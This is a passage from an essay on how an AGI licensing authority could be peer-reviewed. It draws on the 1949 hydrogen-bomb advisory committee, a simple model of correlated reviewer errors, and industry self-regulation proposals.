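People who agree about a model's effects can still disagree about whether to license it, and knowing how the model works does not help to settle that disagreement. Suppose reviewers agree that a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 50,000 lives a year, but would also have a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that killed ten million people. The disaster would kill an average of 10,000 people a year, so anyone who only compares expected deaths would license the model. Someone who thinks that no government may risk the lives of ten million people who never agreed to it would refuse.

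Experts also cannot settle who should benefit from AGI. An economist can estimate how many jobs a model will replace, but cannot determine whether its profits should go to shareholders or to the people who lost those jobs. Whether one public body should control AGI at all is a question about power, and AI experts may have an interest in the answer, since such a body would need to employ people like them.

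In practice, technical judgments and value judgments overlap. How much evidence reviewers demand before calling a model safe depends on whether they think it worse to delay a harmless model or to release a dangerous one. Rasmussen's team said it was not judging whether reactor risk was acceptable, but its choice to count only early deaths made the risk look smaller. Reviewers cannot avoid such choices, but they can state them openly and show how different choices would change the result.

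### The democratic objection

Critics can argue that expert review would make an AGI authority less democratic. AGI could change who has work, which countries are safe and who can give orders to whom. People who have to live with such changes should be able to choose and remove those who decide on them. Voters could not dismiss the heads of an AGI authority or the reviewers, even through their representatives. The reviewers would come from a small, highly educated group, most of whom like the technology enough to have made a career of it. Their values would influence the review through technical choices, in ways few outsiders could detect.

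On this view, a favourable review might do more damage than a critical one. If a member of parliament asked why the authority had licensed a dangerous model, its head could reply that independent experts had approved its procedures. That might be true, but it would not answer the question, and a busy legislature might accept the reply anyway. Over time, the authority could become accountable to experts instead of voters.

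Defenders can reply that a panel with no power to give orders informs a legislature without taking decisions away from it. Politicians depend on experts anyway, and without a review nearly all of those experts would work for the authority or the laboratories. When the National Academies criticised the EPA's methods, Congress used the criticism to give the agency instructions, so elected politicians kept control.

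The reply is convincing only if the legislature can act on what it learns. If it cannot dismiss the authority's heads, it needs other powers, such as changing the law, cutting the budget or letting the authority's mandate expire. Reviews also cannot answer the critics' more basic objection that a body this powerful should not be beyond voters' control. That objection is about whether to create the authority at all, and reviewers have no special standing to decide that.

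### Who would the peers be?

The IAEA can send experienced regulators to Japan because many countries regulate nuclear plants. An AGI authority might be the only body of its kind, in which case nobody outside it would have done its job. If the United States and China each had one, the people best qualified to review one authority would work for the other, and neither country would be likely to let the other's staff in.

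If no other body does the same job as an AGI authority, its reviewers would have to come from bodies that do part of it. Staff of a government institute that tests models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could judge the tests. Aviation or nuclear regulators could judge how the authority investigates incidents and whether it is too close to the companies. But reviewers also have to judge how the authority combines the parts of its job, for example how it weighed a worrying test result against a rival country's progress, and no outside body would have made such a decision. Former senior staff of the authority would understand it best, but they would be judging their old colleagues and perhaps their own decisions.

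### Secret advice on the hydrogen bomb

Secrecy can weaken a review even when excellent reviewers are available. In 1949 the US government had such reviewers on the General Advisory Committee, which by law advised the Atomic Energy Commission. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee, and its members included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi and the president of Harvard, James Conant. Several members had helped to build the atomic bomb, so they were not really outsiders.

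That autumn the government learned that the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. The commission asked its advisers for their view. According to the historians Galison and Bernstein, it asked them about much more than physics, including the weapon's military value and whether the United States would ever use it. Eight of the nine advisers met from 28 to 30 October.

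All eight members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) agreed on the technical findings in their report on the hydrogen bomb. They found that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that a determined effort had "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. Once it worked, they wrote, there would be no limit to its power except the difficulty of delivering it. The members put their policy advice in two annexes that were "not a part of" the report. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing" but wanted the promise to depend on a similar one from the Soviet Union.

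This is a good way to separate expertise from policy, although the members did not keep to it strictly. In the technical part they wrote that the weapon would extend "the policy of exterminating civilian populations". Their technical estimate proved sound, since the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. They were worse at predicting what a foreign government would do. The majority thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but it tested one in 1955.

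President Truman received the advice with the Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), in which the commissioners again listed technical premises separately from wider considerations. They opposed the weapon by three votes to two and wrote that the decision was the president's. After discussing military strategy and diplomacy, the physicist Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, added that he was "keenly aware of [his] lack of special competence in this field".

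Truman also heard from experts on the other side. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence campaigned for the weapon, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have it. Strauss (1949), a commissioner, wrote in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that he believed his own memorandum had started the debate. Senator Brien McMahon asked Truman what the moral difference was between one hydrogen bomb that burned 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that did the same. A physicist could check whether 143 atomic bombs would burn that area, but had no special authority on the moral question.

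On 31 January 1950 a committee of three senior officials recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) based the decision on his responsibility as Commander in Chief. He had every right to overrule Oppenheimer's advisory committee, because he was the one voters had elected and the choice was more about war and morality than physics.

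The secrecy is harder to defend. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, and the commission had advised Truman that a general discussion would reveal no secrets. After a newspaper first reported the story in November, Truman barred officials and scientific advisers from speaking about it in public. On the day of his decision, he told the commission by letter to release no further official information without his approval. By the end of March, the commission had extended its own ban to technical information already in print, according to a newspaper report headed *"HUSH-HUSH" IN U.S. ON H-BOMB*. Meanwhile, scientists who did not advise the government, such as the chemist Harold Urey, had argued publicly for the weapon.

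Conant and others thought that open debate might have changed the outcome, but the evidence for this is mixed. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 percent supported the weapon and 18 percent opposed it, but about half also wanted the government to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before deciding. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something similar, though respondents could not have known that. Even McMahon called for a national debate. When reporters asked about this on 9 February, Truman referred them to a statement by his secretary of state.

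Openness would also have exposed weaknesses in the committee's case. Galison and Bernstein point out that the members never explained why they had accepted slow work on the weapon since 1947 and then turned against it. The government declassified almost all of the report only in 1974, a quarter of a century too late to affect the decision on the weapon, and Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* examined it soon afterwards.

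Secret advice can also be used against advisers, who cannot publish it in their own defense. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that at a later hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, a lawyer pressed him on the majority's statement that a super bomb should never be produced. Oppenheimer lost his clearance, although the commission said his advice was not the reason. Reviewers of an AGI authority would need legal protection for what they write, especially if most people could not read it.

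### Five people out of 300

Secrecy also reduces the number of possible reviewers, because they need clearances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people know enough about training frontier models to review the authority's hardest technical judgments. If 90 percent of them have ties to a frontier laboratory, 30 do not. If half of those can get a clearance, 15 are left, and if a third of the 15 are available, there are five candidates:

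300 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 5

Five people could form a panel, but whoever appointed it would have to take all five, whatever their views. The real number could be lower even if each proportion is right, because foreign experts may be both the least likely to have ties to an American laboratory and the least likely to get an American clearance.

Because the proportions multiply, a modest change in one can greatly change the number of candidates. If 80 percent of the experts had ties instead of 90, the number would double to ten. Paying reviewers properly might have the same effect by making two-thirds of them available.

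A figure like 90 percent is plausible only for people who have trained the largest models. Many more people could review licence files or incident logs, so an authority should not be able to avoid review altogether by citing a shortage of frontier engineers.

### Twelve reviewers who think alike

The authority could have a bigger panel if it accepted people with ties, but the benefit depends on how similar the reviewers' errors are. Suppose n reviewers each estimate the same quantity, such as how often a safeguard fails, and the panel averages their estimates. Each reviewer's error has the same variance, σ², which measures how widely the errors spread. Any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together exactly.

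To find the variance of the average, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ², and divide by n²:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent reviewers it would be σ² divided by their number. The panel is therefore worth this many independent reviewers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twelve reviewers with r at 0.5 are worth 12/6.5, or about 1.8, independent reviewers. Recruiting more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Five reviewers with r at 0.1 are worth about 3.6. The five candidates without ties could therefore produce a better estimate than the twelve, if they are equally skilled and their lack of ties makes their errors less alike.

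The formula covers only errors that scatter around the truth. If all the reviewers rely on the same flawed test, they share a bias that averaging does not remove. Suppose a safeguard fails 10 times in 100, but the standard test misses most failures, so the reviewers' estimates scatter around 4 in 100. The average of a thousand such estimates would still be very close to 4 in 100.

Panels also argue, and one member who spots a mistake can persuade the rest, so a few people from a different background are more valuable than the formula suggests. But persuasion can also make members' judgments look more independent than they are. The eight signatures in October 1949 did not represent eight separate judgments. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he joined Conant in the majority, and he later credited Conant's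 influence. Fermi and Rabi also changed their minds over the weekend.

### An IAEA or an INPO for AI

Several published proposals would copy institutions from the nuclear industry or finance. Most would create bodies to check laboratories, so they would help check an AGI authority only indirectly, and some of those bodies could become the authority themselves.

OpenAI publicly proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA in May 2023. In October 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the idea to staff as one of three ways control of advanced AI might develop, according to Inc. Russia, relaying a report by The Information. The agency would inspect systems, conduct audits and track the use of computing power and energy. These tasks are closer to the IAEA's checks on nuclear material than to its invited reviews of regulators. The agency would need the cooperation of China and the United States,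 but ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported in September that President Trump had said his country "rejects" global control.

Altman's second possibility resembled CERN, the European physics laboratory. The large AI laboratories would merge into one organisation, or work under it, and this organisation would supply models to member countries. It would be very close to an AGI authority, and it would employ most of the people who might otherwise review it.

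Companies are also trying to organise themselves, as the nuclear operators did. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary bodies can make good use of the companies' expertise. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modelled on FINRA, through which US brokers regulate themselves. The new body would turn the companies' safety promises into testable criteria, but the companies had not decided whether it would do the testing itself, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom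 Alo.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. By contrast, a federal regulator supervises FINRA, and INPO's ratings mattered partly because the NRC could close a plant and an insurer read the reports. When a presidential commission considered an INPO for oil drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman wanted any such body to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

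A voluntary body also has trouble with companies that do not want to join. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported that several nuclear startups were balking at joining INPO. In AI, according to Inc. Russia, the heads of Meta and Nvidia oppose the proposed standards body because they think its rules would mainly protect the current market leaders. They have commercial reasons to think so, but it is natural to suspect this of a body run by three competitors.

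Reviewers will need good records. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposed that developers report confidentially to the US government every quarter on how far AI is automating AI research, and report important changes within four business days. An AGI authority's reviewers could compare such reports with the decisions the authority made at the time. The White House's September accord would give reviewers much less information. It does not name the auditors or specify in detail what they must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

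AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' claims about their urgent need for electricity have pushed nuclear regulators to reconsider long-standing safety principles. If so, a government that copies today's nuclear rules may get weaker rules than the ones that earned nuclear regulation its good reputation.

### Remedies and their costs

Fixed review dates would prevent the authority from not inviting reviewers back, as happened after the 2007 mission to Japan. They would not provide peers or security clearances, but they would make it harder to use secrecy as a reason for delay. But a fixed schedule is rigid, and AI changes so fast that a review every two years would often be out of date. The law should therefore also require a review soon after any serious incident.

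**Appointment by another body** keeps an authority from choosing friends as its reviewers, which it will be tempted to do. But a legislature may appoint partisans, and a scientific academy may have links to the laboratories. An academy could nominate candidates and publish their ties, and a committee of legislators from several parties could reject a limited number of them. This would take months, and if there were only five candidates, two rejections would leave a panel of three.

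**Mixed and foreign membership** helps when an authority has few true peers and when reviewers share the same views. Suppose six of the twelve reviewers are AI researchers and six are safety specialists from other industries. If the correlation between reviewers' errors, r, is 0.5 within each group but 0.1 between the groups, the panel is equivalent to about 2.9 independent reviewers, compared with 1.8 if r were 0.5 throughout. The gain shrinks if the safety specialists make larger errors because they know less about AI. A mixed panel will also disagree more and take longer to finish. Foreign regulators would be the closest to true peers, but few governments would let them read the most sensitive files.

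**The reviewers' own technical staff** could repeat the authority's tests and keep track of what it promised at the last review. The panel would then depend less on the authority for information and on the laboratories for tools, a dependence METR's investigators could not avoid. Congress did something similar in 1949, when McMahon, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, told its staff to study the hydrogen bomb and international control. The committee published the result (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1950). McMahon was one of the weapon's strongest supporters, so staff who are independent of an agency may still depend on a politician. Technical staff would also be expensive, because the panel would have to compete with laboratory salaries and repeating tests takes a lot of computing power. Fixed terms would reduce the risk that staff come to share the authority's outlook.

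**Divestment and cooling-off periods** would enlarge the pool of people without financial ties. If one in ten of the 270 experts with ties gave them up, 27 more people would be eligible. At the same rates of clearance and availability, four or five of them could serve, which would nearly double the panel. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, but divestment should become easier because OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to list theirs, according to Inc. Russia. Selling could still cost an engineer an enormous amount if the shares kept rising. A two-year gap between leaving a laboratory and joining the panel would leave reviewers' knowledge out of date, and a ban on going back would deter some of them from joining. Selling shares also does not change what people believe, so r might barely fall.

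**A public version of each report** is the most direct way to counter secrecy. The reviewers should write it, and the authority should be able to remove only specific secrets. In 1949, such a version could have included most of what mattered for the policy decision. Publication might make the authority's staff more guarded in interviews, and attackers might learn something from seeing where text was removed.

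**A duty to reply to the legislature** responds to the democratic objection. By a fixed date, the authority would have to tell legislators what it will do about each recommendation, or why it refuses. It should also identify the decisions that rest on values, so that legislators can argue about those without understanding the tests. A small committee with security clearances could read the secret parts, though its members could not tell voters what they had read. Replying would take some staff time, and reviewers who want a high acceptance rate might start to make only easy recommendations.

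Some of these remedies conflict. Foreign members make a panel more independent but cannot read all the files, and long cooling-off periods exclude the people who know current methods. One way around this is to split the panel. Five reviewers with clearances would see everything. A larger group without clearances, including foreigners and critics, would choose the questions and judge the authority's methods as far as the authority can describe them openly. The five would then have to state publicly whether anything secret undermined the larger group's conclusions. The larger group would have to trust the five, but their names and statements would be public.
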